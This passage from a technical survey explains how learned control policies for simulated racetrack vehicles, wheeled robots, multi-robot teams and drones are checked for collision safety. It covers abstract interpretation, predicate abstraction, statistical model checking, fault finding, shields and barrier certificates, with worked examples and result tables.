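2. The network analyser, either DeepSymbol or ERAN, computes a range for each of the nine outputs. Every action whose output could be the highest counts as possible.
3. Crab moves the vehicle by each possible action, and also without acceleration wherever noise may occur. It checks for walls along the whole path of the move, so the vehicle cannot jump over one unnoticed.
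4. Runs that have crashed or reached a goal end here. Crab collects the remaining positions and velocities into a new set and returns to step 1.

This worked only after the team removed two sources of false alarms. The first was that Crab stored the possible actions as a single interval. If the network can choose only action 1 or action 7, the interval from 1 to 7 adds five actions that it would never choose. The team therefore used a representation that can store separate intervals.

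The second was the map, which the program stores in an array. Analysers often summarise an array by a few values, and if a summary mixes walls with free cells, the analyser treats every move as a possible crash. The team's version looks up exactly the cells the vehicle could be in.

### Which starting cells pass

The team analysed each starting cell separately, over at most 50 steps. The table shows the results for well-trained networks with DeepSymbol as the network analyser. In these tests, the vehicle could ignore the policy only when it was more than three cells from any wall.

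| Map | Starting cells | Proved to reach a goal without a crash | Proved not to crash, but may not reach a goal | Average time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 233 | 216 | 1 | 15 min |
| Big | 549 | 455 | 0 | 19 min |
| Ring | nearly 700 | 499 | 6 | 12 min |

Crab proved nothing for any starting cell when it had to assume that the network could return any action, so the gain comes entirely from analysing the network together with the program.

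The guarantee is stronger for the cells in the third column. A run ends when it reaches a goal, so a vehicle that starts in one of these cells never crashes. For the cells in the fourth column, the proof covers only 50 steps.

A comparison with ERAN shows that some of the remaining cells are false alarms. On the ring, ERAN ruled out a crash from 556 cells and DeepSymbol from 505, for the same program and network. If both tools are sound, at least 51 of the cells that DeepSymbol could not verify are safe. Christakis and colleagues describe the two tools' results as comparable, which is true for reaching the goal but less so for avoiding a crash. ERAN took about half as long as DeepSymbol on the small map but more than 1.5 times as long on the ring.

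The paper reports on 26 variants of the benchmark. Its experiments cover 20 combinations of map, network and program, and repeating six of them with ERAN appears to account for the rest. The variants changed the results in several ways:

- **Noise closer to walls.** When the vehicle could also ignore the policy three cells from a wall, the number of proofs fell, and it fell again when this could happen two cells from a wall. The team did not try noise right next to walls, where no starting cell would have passed.
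- **An undecided network.** In one variant, the vehicle may take any action to which the network might give a confidence above 25%. On the big map, the number of cells proved to reach a goal fell from 455 to 109 with DeepSymbol and from 459 to 131 with ERAN.
- **Less training.** Networks that earned about half or a third of the maximum reward passed from fewer cells. On the big map, however, the worst network was proved free of crashes, without being sure to reach a goal, from more cells than the mediocre one. The team suspects that training punished crashes more than standing still, so the network learned caution first.
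- **Lookahead.** The program can simulate the policy one or three steps ahead and reverse the acceleration if it foresees a crash. This made some further cells provable, but the average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 72 and 107. A few cells passed with one step of lookahead and failed with three, because the more complicated program was harder to analyse precisely.

### Grouping states by predicates

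The 2021 method follows the runs from one starting cell at a time. Vinzent and colleagues instead divide all states into groups and determine which groups can follow which. The user supplies a list of predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as "the wall is at least 5 cells away". States for which every predicate has the same truth value form one abstract state. An abstract state A has a transition to an abstract state B if there is a state s in A that meets three conditions:

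- The rules allow some action a in s.
- The policy chooses a in s.
- Taking a in s can lead to a state in B.

The program starts with the abstract states that contain a starting state and follows the transitions until it finds no new abstract states. If it never reaches an abstract state that contains a crash, the policy is safe for any number of steps, because every real run corresponds to a path through the abstract states. Vinzent and colleagues call the method policy predicate abstraction. Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the second condition, so it covers everything any policy might do.

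The program checks whether a transition exists by sending the three conditions to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each neuron in the network is a rectified linear unit and adds a constraint.

### One abstract transition, worked out

In one example, a vehicle heads straight for a long wall d cells away at a speed v of at most 3. It can hold its speed or brake, which lowers v by 1, and it crashes when d ≤ 0. The policy is a tiny network that scores "hold" at 0.5 and "brake" at max(0, 3v − d), then picks the action with the higher score. The predicates are d ≥ 1, d ≥ 5 and v ≥ 2.

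Let A be the abstract state "near and fast", where the first and third predicates are true and the second is false. Let B contain the crashes, where d ≥ 1 is false. Can "hold" lead from A to B? The solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy all of these constraints:

- 1 ≤ d ≤ 4 and 2 ≤ v ≤ 3 (the vehicle is in A)
- d′ = d − v (it holds its speed)
- d′ ≤ 0 (it ends in B)
- 0.5 > max(0, 3v − d) (the network prefers "hold")

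Without the last line there is a solution, since a vehicle 2 cells away at speed 3 hits the wall. Adding the last line leaves no solution, because the network selects "hold" only if d is at least 3v, so at least 6 here, and no state in A is that far away. The abstract transition therefore does not exist under this policy.

The solver must also check "brake", and it finds a solution in which a vehicle 1 cell from the wall at speed 2 slows to speed 1 and still hits it. A therefore has a transition to a crash.

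That may be a false alarm. From 10 cells away at speed 3, this policy holds its speed once, brakes twice, rolls on at speed 1 and stops 2 cells from the wall. It never enters the state with d = 1 and v = 2. But the run begins in the abstract state "far and fast", which also contains a vehicle 5 cells away at speed 3, and braking from there leads into A. The abstraction therefore contains a path to a crash that no real run from this start can follow. More predicates would separate these states but would require more solver queries.

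### Making the solver fast enough

The general-purpose solver Z3 was too slow to be practical on queries that contain a whole network. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first allow fractional positions and speeds, so that they can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If Marabou finds no solution, there is none in whole numbers either. If it returns a fractional value, such as d = 2.5, the program runs the query again, once with d ≤ 2 and once with d ≥ 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. The result is as exact as Z3's. Skipping these extra queries, which would make the abstraction coarser, saved only a little time.

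Analysing the problem under a fixed policy makes each query harder but removes many transitions. With many predicates, having fewer transitions can save more time than the harder queries add, so verifying the network was sometimes faster than analysing the same problem without a policy.

### Proofs that depend on leaving something out

The Racetrack test used the small map with 1,000 random starting states, no noise, and networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Predicate abstraction proved no starting state safe until the predicates distinguished every state. No abstraction remained at that point, so plain enumeration is the better method here. A likely reason for the failure is that one cell or one unit of speed can decide whether the vehicle crashes, so almost any grouping mixes safe states with unsafe ones.

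Abstraction did much better on Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. A move may fail, which raises a counter recording the cost of moving that block. Enumeration has to distinguish every combination of counter values, but the abstraction can ignore the counters because they have little to do with safety. It proved all the starting states safe. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. The user had to choose the predicates in all these tests.

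Vinzent and colleagues also tried bounded model checking, which uses a solver to search directly for a run of a given length that ends in an unsafe state. Each query contains one copy of the network per step, so network size matters a great deal. Each test had a 12-hour time limit.

| | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack: time to find a crash | 37 s | 40 s | 317 s |
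| Racetrack: longest runs checked | 12 steps | 11 steps | 7 steps |
| Six blocks: longest runs checked | 6 steps | 5 steps | 4 steps |
| Truck with packages: time to find an unsafe run | 57 s | 5.7 h | none found |

Predicate abstraction avoids this growth because each of its queries covers a single step and needs only one copy of the network.

Two simplifications weaken these results as evidence about driving. This version of Racetrack checks for a wall only where a move ends, so a fast vehicle can cut through the corner of a wall without crashing. A run also ends if the policy chooses an action that the rules forbid, and it counts as safe if nothing unsafe has happened by then.

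### Estimating the chance of a crash

Statistical model checking simulates many runs with random noise to estimate how often a policy crashes, rather than trying to prove that it is safe. Gros and colleagues applied it to learned Racetrack policies in 2020. Christakis and colleagues contrast its probabilistic guarantees with the definite guarantees of their own method.

Under a standard bound, about 18,400 simulated runs are enough to estimate the probability of a crash to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The result applies to one starting state, or to one fixed way of drawing starting states at random. Repeating the test for each of the 233 starting cells on the small map would take about 4.3 million runs. For this reason, Vinzent and colleagues consider the method limited to small numbers of starting states.

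Unlike a proof, the estimate also depends on how likely the noise is. Suppose the vehicle ignores the policy in 10% of steps and crashes only if this happens six times in a row at one particular place. With one attempt per run, the probability of this crash is one in a million per run, so 18,400 runs would contain no such crash about 98% of the time. The statistical guarantee would still be correct, since it allows for an error of one percentage point. A proof would fail because the crash is possible, but the failure would not show whether the crash happens once in a million runs or in every second run.

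### Which decision caused the crash?

Neither a failed proof nor a high crash rate shows that the policy made a mistake. The small map has fewer than 240 free cells, so the 1,000 starting states of Vinzent and colleagues must include vehicles that are already moving, and some may be moving too fast to stop. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, separate such cases from real mistakes with three definitions:

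- A state is *safe* if some policy, not necessarily the one under test, avoids every crash from there, whatever the random outcomes.
- A state is a *bug* if it is safe but the policy under test can crash from it.
- A decision is a *fault* if the policy makes it in a safe state and one of its possible outcomes is a state that is not safe.

The following run towards a long wall shows the difference. There is no noise, and the vehicle is safe if d is greater than v(v − 1)/2.

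| Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop in time | Policy's decision | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 2 | accelerate | no |
| 11 | 3 | 4 | accelerate | no |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | hold speed | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | brake | no |
| 0 | 3 | – | crash | – |

The first three states are bugs, because the vehicle could still have stopped. Only the decision to hold speed at 7 cells is a fault, because braking there would have stopped the vehicle one cell from the wall. A developer who looked only at the last decision before the crash would see the policy braking, which was the best action available by then. If the run had started 3 cells from the wall at speed 4, it would contain a crash but no fault, and retraining the policy on that run would achieve nothing.

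Noise changes which decisions count as faults. If noise can cancel any acceleration at any time, a vehicle that has started to move may never slow down. Every moving vehicle is then unsafe, and the only fault is to set off from a standstill. Vinzent and colleagues left noise out of Racetrack because a crash would otherwise always have been possible. Christakis and colleagues kept noise but turned it off near walls.

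### Finding crashes, then working backwards

Jain and colleagues first search for crashes by fuzzing, or running the policy many times on varied inputs. When an action has several possible outcomes, their program selects the one with the smallest estimated distance to a crash. For example, if the crash condition is d ≤ 0, the estimated distance from d = 7 is 7. If outcomes tie, the program can look further ahead. Guided fuzzing found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, especially with unlimited lookahead, which was also by far the slowest version. No version found an unsafe run in Blocksworld.

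The program then works backward through each unsafe run and decides whether each state is safe. Its most effective algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches for different actions that avoid every unsafe state, whatever the outcomes. A loop that the vehicle could drive forever without crashing is enough, even if it never reaches a goal. The algorithm stores its results so that it does not repeat work for earlier states of the same run.

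Finding a safe alternative usually took a fraction of a second. Proving that none exists can take much longer, because the search must rule out every alternative. Confirming a fault requires such a proof for the state after the decision. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. Any run that goes from a safe state to a crash must contain a fault where it leaves the safe states, so in the other 14%, either the starting state was already unsafe or the search did not finish.

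Jain and colleagues did not test Racetrack. Their closest problem has a truck that moves along a line of cells, changes its speed by one unit at a time, and must not drive off either end. Fuzzing, like any simulation, cannot prove a policy safe, but a fault identified from one of its crashes is a proven fact about the model, not a statistical estimate.

They also ask how large a repair would have to be. A bug may disappear if the policy changes only one decision in any run. In the run above, braking at 7 cells would be enough if the policy then kept braking on its own. Searching only for one-decision repairs was a faster way to show that none exists, but it confirmed far fewer bugs overall, since many need more than one change.

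Developers can also use bugs to train the policy. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, start some of the training runs from states in which tests have shown the policy to perform badly. Their broader definition of a bug includes any state where the policy could earn more reward. To find bugs without computing the best possible policy, they compare pairs of states in which every solution for the harder state also works for the easier one. If the policy consistently does worse from the easier state, that state is a bug. Across six games and simplified driving tasks, the results were clearly positive in two, slightly positive in two and mixed in two. The number of bugs clearly fell on a simulated highway but rose for some policies at a simulated intersection.

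## Mobile robots that avoid walls and one another

Small wheeled robots are easier to verify than cars or aircraft because they can stop almost at once and often choose from only a few actions. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked 780 policies for the same robot. Each policy had reached its target in at least 96% of training runs, but only two passed every check.

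### Seven beams and three actions

The robot, a TurtleBot3 research platform about 18 cm wide, must reach a target without a map of the room. Its policy receives nine numbers: the distances measured by seven laser beams, up to 1 m, and the target's direction and distance. The beams are 30 degrees apart and cover the half-circle ahead. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and picks one of three actions: drive forward 5 cm, or turn 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

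Three of the team's six properties concern collisions, one for each of the three middle beams. The policy must not choose "forward" when the beam in question measures at most 18.5 cm and the other six measure at least 20 cm. The laser sits at the robot's centre, and the body takes up 13.5 cm of the measured distance. That leaves at most 5 cm, which a forward step covers. If the policy violates the property, the robot hits the obstacle within two steps, although it could have turned away.

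The other three properties concern loops in which the robot turns forever and never reaches the target. Checking for a loop requires predicting what the robot will measure after each turn, which normally takes a map. The team avoided this by making each turn equal to the angle between adjacent beams. After a right turn, each beam except the rightmost points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings carry over. If the robot turns right and then left, it is back where it began, and because the policy always chooses the same action for the same input, it repeats these two turns forever. Twelve turns in one direction make a full circle and have the same effect.

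A forward step changes all seven readings by amounts that depend on the room, so this method does not work for driving. The collision checks therefore cover only one decision, while the loop checks cover 2 or 12.

### Choosing among 780 policies

The team trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, using 52 random seeds for each, and saved every policy at five points during training. They used the verifier Marabou to check each saved policy against each property. The table shows how many of the 260 policies per algorithm violated each property.

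| Property | Decisions covered | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead and to the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead and to the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Turning right and left forever | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling left forever | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circling right forever | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Single-decision checks usually took seconds. About 29% of the 12-decision checks ended without a result, nearly always because they reached the 12-hour limit, so the true numbers in the last two rows may be higher.

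752 policies violated at least one collision property. Of the 28 that remained, only two, both trained with PPO, also passed the loop checks. To choose between them, the team used the verifier to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each policy might still drive forward. This distance was about 42 cm for one and 88 cm for the other. The team preferred the first because an overcautious robot takes longer routes and may never reach a target close to an obstacle.

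Training for longer sometimes made a policy worse. The team found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a policy passed a circling check and then failed it later in training. A developer should therefore verify the exact version that will run on the robot.

Amir and colleagues also tried a much faster search, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favours the wrong action. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. The team started each check only from the middle of the permitted ranges, and the search might have found more violations with several starting points.

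### What a pass leaves open

The violations are real, but a policy could pass verification and still drive at an obstacle. The team counted a violation only if "forward" outscored both turns by a set margin, and they chose a margin larger than the winning action's lead in three quarters of the decisions they sampled.

The properties also don't rule out every collision. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 22 cm away. No property applies, so the robot may drive forward until it is 17 cm from the wall. The beams on either side of the middle one now measure 19.6 cm, but the property for an obstacle straight ahead applies only if they measure at least 20 cm. The robot may therefore drive forward again and hit the wall. A thin obstacle can also go unnoticed between two beams, which are 10 cm apart at a distance of 20 cm.

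*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks policies by their safety rate, the share of states along recorded runs that pass a collision check. At each state, a verifier bounds the actions that the policy could choose if every input were off by up to 0.01. The program then simulates nine actions from this range for one control interval each and checks for collisions. The table compares the safety rate with the average cost, which counts the steps a robot spends within 50 cm of an obstacle.

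| Policy | Runs ending in a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| RCPO (limits the average cost) | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA (limits the cost of the worst runs) | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| VIA on a physical robot, 500 runs | 8.0% | – | 99.2% |

He and colleagues argue that the safety rate reveals risks that the average cost misses, because RCPO has a lower cost than VIA, their own method, but also a lower safety rate. The safety rate can also mislead, since it ranks TD3 above RCPO although TD3 crashed almost four times as often. When VIA moved to the physical robot, its safety rate rose slightly, but its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%. The two rates can differ in this way because a run has many states and one bad decision is enough for a crash. He and colleagues write that their check is not a formal proof of closed-loop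 safety.

### No collisions in 100 trials, but unsafe inputs

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) compares testing and verification directly. In the paper's Particle World, a small agent crosses an arena with walls and obstacles, and a collision ends the run. The policy receives the positions of the agent and the target and the free distance to the agent's left, right, top and bottom. It scores these four directions, and the agent moves in the one with the highest score, by 0.055 units times that score.

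The team trained more than 250 policies and picked the best five. These reached the target in 91 to 97% of runs, and none of them collided in 100 random trials. For every policy, the verifier then found an input that makes the agent move further in some direction than the free distance in that direction.

The two results are compatible, because 100 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below about 3%. In another test in the paper, the same five policies collided at rates of 0.21 to 0.62%. The paper does not say whether these are percentages of runs or of steps. If they are percentages of runs, the chance that all five policies would complete 100 runs each without a collision is about one in six.

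The verifier proved that each network gives a wrong answer for at least one combination of eight input values between 0 and 1, but not that the agent can ever receive that combination. The query lets all eight values vary independently, so it may combine an obstacle right beside the agent with a position that is in open space on all five of the arena's maps. Even if some position produces the unsafe input, the policy may never take the agent there. To show that a crash is reachable, one would have to trace the unsafe input back to the starting set, as Bak and Tran did for aircraft.

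The measured collision rates imply that each policy must reach some unsafe inputs, though not necessarily the ones the verifier found, because an agent can collide only if it moves further than the free distance. The unsafe inputs in the TurtleBot study are easier to reproduce because they don't include the robot's position on a map. Someone could arrange obstacles around the robot to produce almost any seven readings, and a robot that started there would crash.

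If the verifier had found no unsafe input for a policy, this would have proved that the agent never moves further than the free distance, and so can't hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors detect, however long it runs. None of the hundreds of policies that the team analysed passed this test.

Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the unsafe policies and added a shield, as Prebet and colleagues did for the highway car. When the shield checked every decision, a run took 31 to 40 times as long to compute as without it. To reduce this time, Corsi's team divided the input space into regions and used Marabou to prove some of them safe, which took about two hours per policy. With the shield off in those regions, it checked only 29 to 45% of decisions, and runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without it.

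### Two robots that react to each other

When the obstacle is another robot with its own learned policy, whether the two collide depends on both networks. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents ReBAR, a method that searches backwards from a collision between two such robots. Bak and Tran also searched backwards from a collision, between aircraft, but their intruder flew straight whatever the drone did.

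Searching forwards often fails near obstacles because a robot may pass an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. If a tool encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex shape, the shape also covers the obstacle, so the tool raises a false alarm. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example where only the backward method proves safety. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, likewise certified a ground robot that the forward method had failed to certify, but their obstacle did not move.

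Dong and colleagues define the crash set by the position of robot 2 relative to robot 1, because two moving robots can collide anywhere on the floor. Each robot has a radius of 0.5 units, so they touch when their centres are 1 unit apart. The crash set is the square of relative positions with both coordinates between −1 and 1. It covers every contact, but its corners also include positions where the robots don't touch, with centres up to about 1.4 units apart.

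In the main test, each robot can move up to 1 unit per step in each coordinate, so their relative position can change by up to 2. Whatever the policies do, a collision at the next step is possible only if both relative coordinates are now between −3 and 3. ReBAR calculates how much of this larger square the two networks rule out. For a chosen direction a, it solves the following problem, where p is the relative position now:

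minimise a · p, such that

- both robots are in the region under study,
- each moves as its network commands, given measurements with a bounded error,
- their relative position after the move is in the crash set.

With a = (1, 0), the answer is the leftmost relative position from which a collision can follow, so every position further left is safe for the next step. Other directions give other boundaries, and together they form a polygon that contains every dangerous relative position. As in Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control study, an on/off variable represents each neuron, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good solvers exist. ReBAR solves one such programme for each side of the polygon.

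If the whole polygon lies inside the crash set, only robots that are already colliding can collide at the next step. A pair that starts apart therefore stays apart at every later step. The proof assumes that the robots never leave the region under study.

It also checks only the end of each step. Suppose robot 2 is at (1.1, 0) relative to robot 1, and one step later at (0, 1.1). Both positions are outside the crash set, but if the robots move in straight lines, they come within 0.78 units of each other halfway through the step and collide.

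### Two million samples and an unsafe pair

Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a conventional collision-avoidance algorithm, on a million examples from a 10-by-10-unit floor. The networks imitated it closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001. ReBAR allowed each measured coordinate to be off by 0.5 units and took about 11 seconds. It could not prove the pair safe because the polygon extended beyond the crash set, particularly where robot 2 was to the lower right of robot 1. This makes sense because robot 2's goal is to the upper left of robot 1's, so the robots have to pass each other.

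The team compared the polygon with 2 million random simulations. Every sampled position that led to a collision lay inside it, as it should, but the polygon was larger than the area those positions covered. Dong and colleagues write that ReBAR identified unsafe cases the sampling missed. This is plausible, because the robots' positions and measurement errors alone account for eight variables, and a grid of 2 million samples would have only about six values for each. However, some of the extra area may be false alarms.

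To look further ahead, ReBAR uses the polygon as a new crash set and repeats the calculation. The team did this for five steps.

### The check while the robots move

A pair that fails the offline proof may still be safe in most positions. Before each step, the robots can therefore check whether any relative position that fits their current estimates lies inside the polygon. If none does, they cannot be in collision after the next step. This check is a small linear programme that doesn't include the networks, and it takes about 1.4 milliseconds.

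Dong and colleagues give two examples. In the first, robot 2 is 1.5 to 5 units to the right of robot 1 and up to 2 units below it. The check raises an alarm, and simulations confirm that some of these positions lead to a collision. In the second, robot 2 is 1.5 to 3.5 units to the left and up to 2 units above. The check finds no danger, and no simulated run collides. The robots may be equally close in both cases, so a rule based on distance alone could not distinguish the two cases.

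A warning one step ahead is enough for these robots because in the model they can stop immediately. The team also analysed robots whose networks control acceleration, which took about 10 seconds. One step's warning may come too late for those robots, so they would need the polygons for several steps.

The 1.4 milliseconds also exclude communication, which can take much longer. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a different online check on eight drones outdoors. Each drone computes a box around the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it, and compares it with the boxes it receives. One check took 500 to 520 milliseconds, including roughly 300 to 500 for broadcasting. The boxes come from a simple motion model, so this method does not analyse a learned policy.

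### Up to ten robots

For larger groups, ReBAR analyses each pair of robots separately, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of robots. Each network receives the states of all the robots, so the analysis of one pair must account for every possible position of the others. The totals below assume that one computer analyses the pairs one after another.

| Robots | Pairs | Offline time per pair | Offline total | Online total |
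|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 3 min | 1.5 ms |
| 5 | 10 | 202 s | 34 min | 13 ms |
| 7 | 21 | 260 s | 91 min | 29 ms |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 4 h | 72 ms |

Enough computers could check all 45 pairs at once in a little over five minutes. The networks in this test have two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The team did not train these robots to avoid one another, so the test measures computing time and does not show whether ten learned policies can be safe together.

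### With and without a model of motion

The collision checks on the TurtleBot need only the network, the robot's size and the length of a forward step. They apply in any room, and a failure is immediately useful to a developer with other policies to choose from. But they can't rule out a crash over several steps, as the flat-wall example shows.

ReBAR can rule out collisions at every future step, but it requires far more information. The robots must move exactly as a linear model predicts, and each robot's estimate of the others' positions must be within the assumed error. The verifier also needs every robot's network, so the proof does not cover a person who walks through the room. Even then, the only pair that Dong and colleagues report as safe at every future step is one moving robot and one stationary robot.

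To use ReBAR on the TurtleBot, someone would have to add an observation model like the one for the racing car. Such a model requires a map of the room, but the TurtleBot's policies are meant to work without a map.

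## Drones among obstacles: training with verification and barrier certificates

In most of the studies above, researchers trained a policy first and verified it afterwards. Many policies failed, and a failed proof often left it unclear whether the policy was unsafe or just hard to analyse. Researchers can instead aim for a provable policy from the beginning, either by running the verifier during training or by looking for a barrier certificate, a second function whose sign proves that the policy never crashes.

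### Running the verifier during training

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train policies for cars and drones so that the first K steps of every run are provably safe. They replace the equations of motion with a network of rectified linear units. K steps of motion then form one deep network, in which copies of the policy alternate with copies of the motion network. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN computes bounds on where the vehicle can be after each step.

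These bounds can guide the training because the verifier computes them with differentiable operations. Wu and colleagues add a term to the usual training objective that is zero if the bounds stay inside the safe region and positive otherwise. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to move the bounds back inside. The added term penalises unsafe policies, but also safe ones whose bounds are too loose to prove their safety.

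The horizon grows during training. Training on later steps can make earlier ones unsafe, so the program keeps a list of starting cells that violated safety at a shorter horizon, or came close, and continues to train on them. It also extends the horizon by several steps at a time, because a policy that is safe for exactly ten steps may leave the drone just short of an obstacle and flying towards it, and then no small change to the policy will make the eleventh step safe.

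Every extra step makes the combined network deeper. To save time and memory, the program cuts the horizon into intervals and uses the bounds at the end of one interval as the starting box for the next. For a car following a lane, 20 rounds of training on one cell with a 20-step horizon took 25 seconds with the horizon split and 186 seconds without splitting. Restarting from a box loses relations between variables, such as the one between speed and gap. Wu and colleagues expect the effect to be small because training tightens the bounds.

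### Several controllers, each for part of the starting set

Even after this training, the team could not prove one controller safe from every starting cell. For a drone flying in three dimensions, a single controller passed from only 74.7% of them. The program therefore builds a collection:

1. It verifies the policy on every starting cell and saves it together with the cells that pass.
2. It groups the remaining cells by the constraint they violate, for example by which obstacle the drone might hit.
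3. For each group, it trains a copy of the policy further, verifies the copy on that group, and saves it with the cells that pass.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every cell has a controller.

At the start of a flight, the drone looks up the controller for its cell and uses that controller for the whole run.

To see why this helps, suppose an obstacle lies ahead of a row of possible starting points, and drones from the left end should pass it on the left and drones from the right end on the right. A network of this kind is a continuous function, so its steering command changes gradually along the row, and somewhere in the middle it steers neither way. A drone that starts there hits the obstacle or has to stop in front of it. Even a very thin band of such starting points makes a proof for the whole row fail. With two controllers, one can pass on the left from every point in the left half,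 and the other can pass on the right from every point in the right half. The drone looks up which one to use in a table, so the choice can change abruptly from one cell to the next.

Saving controllers also prevents later training from undoing progress. Amir and colleagues found that some robot policies passed a check but failed it later in training. Here, a cell that has a verified controller keeps it even if later copies fail the check.

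However, the procedure is not guaranteed to end. If the starting set contains an inevitable collision state, retraining cannot produce a controller for the cell containing that state. The lookup also works only within the starting set, so the drone cannot simply choose a new controller after the last proven step.

### One second of proven flight

Wu and colleagues compared their method with six existing safe reinforcement learning methods on five tasks. The horizons in the table are the longest for which the verifier could prove every starting cell safe.

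| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Steps proved, best of the other methods | Controllers | Cells that one controller could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a lane | 3 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 100% |
| Car among five moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Drone in a vertical plane, five fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 | 97.6% |
| Drone in a vertical plane, five moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 96.9% |
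| Drone in three dimensions, five fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | several | 74.7% |

A single bad cell determines a method's score, so the comparison is harsh on the other methods. In the lane-following task, a policy trained with a method called RESPO was provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the cells, but its score was only 7 because a few cells failed early. The new method covers those last cells too, but its average reward is much lower, at 214 against RESPO's 383. On the other tasks, its reward was closer to that of the best of the other methods, and it was the highest of all in the road task with moving obstacles.

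The drone among moving obstacles is the best example of why the verifier should be used during training. For five of the six other methods, the verifier could not prove any cell safe for 50 steps, although over 99% of simulated flights were safe. Most of those failures must be false alarms, because the policies had not been trained to keep the verifier's bounds tight.

For the drone in a vertical plane, the proof covers 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or one second of flight. A full run has 500 steps, and the moving obstacles complete only a tenth of their routes in that second. A drone could be safe at the end of it and still be unable to avoid a crash. In simulations from ten million random starts, the new policies stayed safe for all 500 steps on every task. This suggests that fewer than about one in three million starts are unsafe, but the proofs cover only the first 15 to 80 steps, depending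 on the task.

The proof also covers only the motion network, not the equations it approximates. For the lane-following car, this network has only two layers of eight neurons. Extending the proof to the equations would require bounding the network's approximation error and accounting for it in the proof. Checking only at the end of each step matters less here than for aircraft, because a drone would have to fly faster than 5 m/s to cross the thinnest fixed obstacle, which is 0.1 m thick, between two checks. It could still clip a corner at a lower speed.

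### Three conditions that rule out a crash forever

A barrier certificate has no horizon. Like the closed sets in the cruise-control study, it shows that the vehicle can never leave a safe region. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

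- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the starting set.
- B(x) > 0 for every x in the crash set.
- B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x) for every x outside the crash set, where x′ = f(x, π(x)) is the next state under the policy and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A run begins with B at or below zero. If B(x) ≤ 0, then λ·B(x) ≤ 0, so the third condition gives B(x′) ≤ 0. The same argument applies at every later step, so B never becomes positive. Since B is positive throughout the crash set, the run never enters it.

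Suppose a drone faces a wall, and the only state variable is its distance d from the wall, between 0 and 10 m. It crashes if d ≤ 0.5 and starts anywhere from 4 to 10 m away. Once a second, the policy moves it forward by half of whatever distance it has beyond 2 m, and backs it away if it is closer than that. The next distance is

d′ = d − (d − 2)/2 = d/2 + 1

Let B(d) = 1 − d and λ = 1/2. B lies between −9 and −3 in the starting set and between 0.5 and 1 in the crash set. For the third condition, B(d′) = 1 − (d/2 + 1) = −d/2, which is 1/2 less than λ·B(d) = 1/2 − d/2 at every distance, so all three conditions hold. If the drone starts at 10 m, its next distances are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2 m. The certificate proves, without following any individual run, that no run from the starting set ever comes closer than 1 m.

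A failed check rules out only the candidate certificate, because a poor choice of B can fail even when the policy is safe. For example, the function 3 − d also has the right sign on both sets, but it rises from −0.5 at 3.5 m to +0.25 one second later, at 2.75 m.

### Why a learned certificate needs its own proof

A formula like 1 − d is impractical to guess for a drone with 12 state variables and a neural network as its policy. Researchers therefore often train a second network to serve as B, penalising it at sampled states where it violates a condition. A network that meets the conditions at every sample may still violate one between samples, in which case it does not prove the policy safe.

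Suppose the policy in the example has a defect that moves the drone forward by 3 m whenever d is between 3.00 and 3.01 m. The function 1 − d still satisfies the two sign conditions, and it satisfies the third everywhere outside this 1 cm band, which random samples can easily miss. But a drone that starts 10 m away is exactly 3 m away after three seconds, and then it hits the wall.

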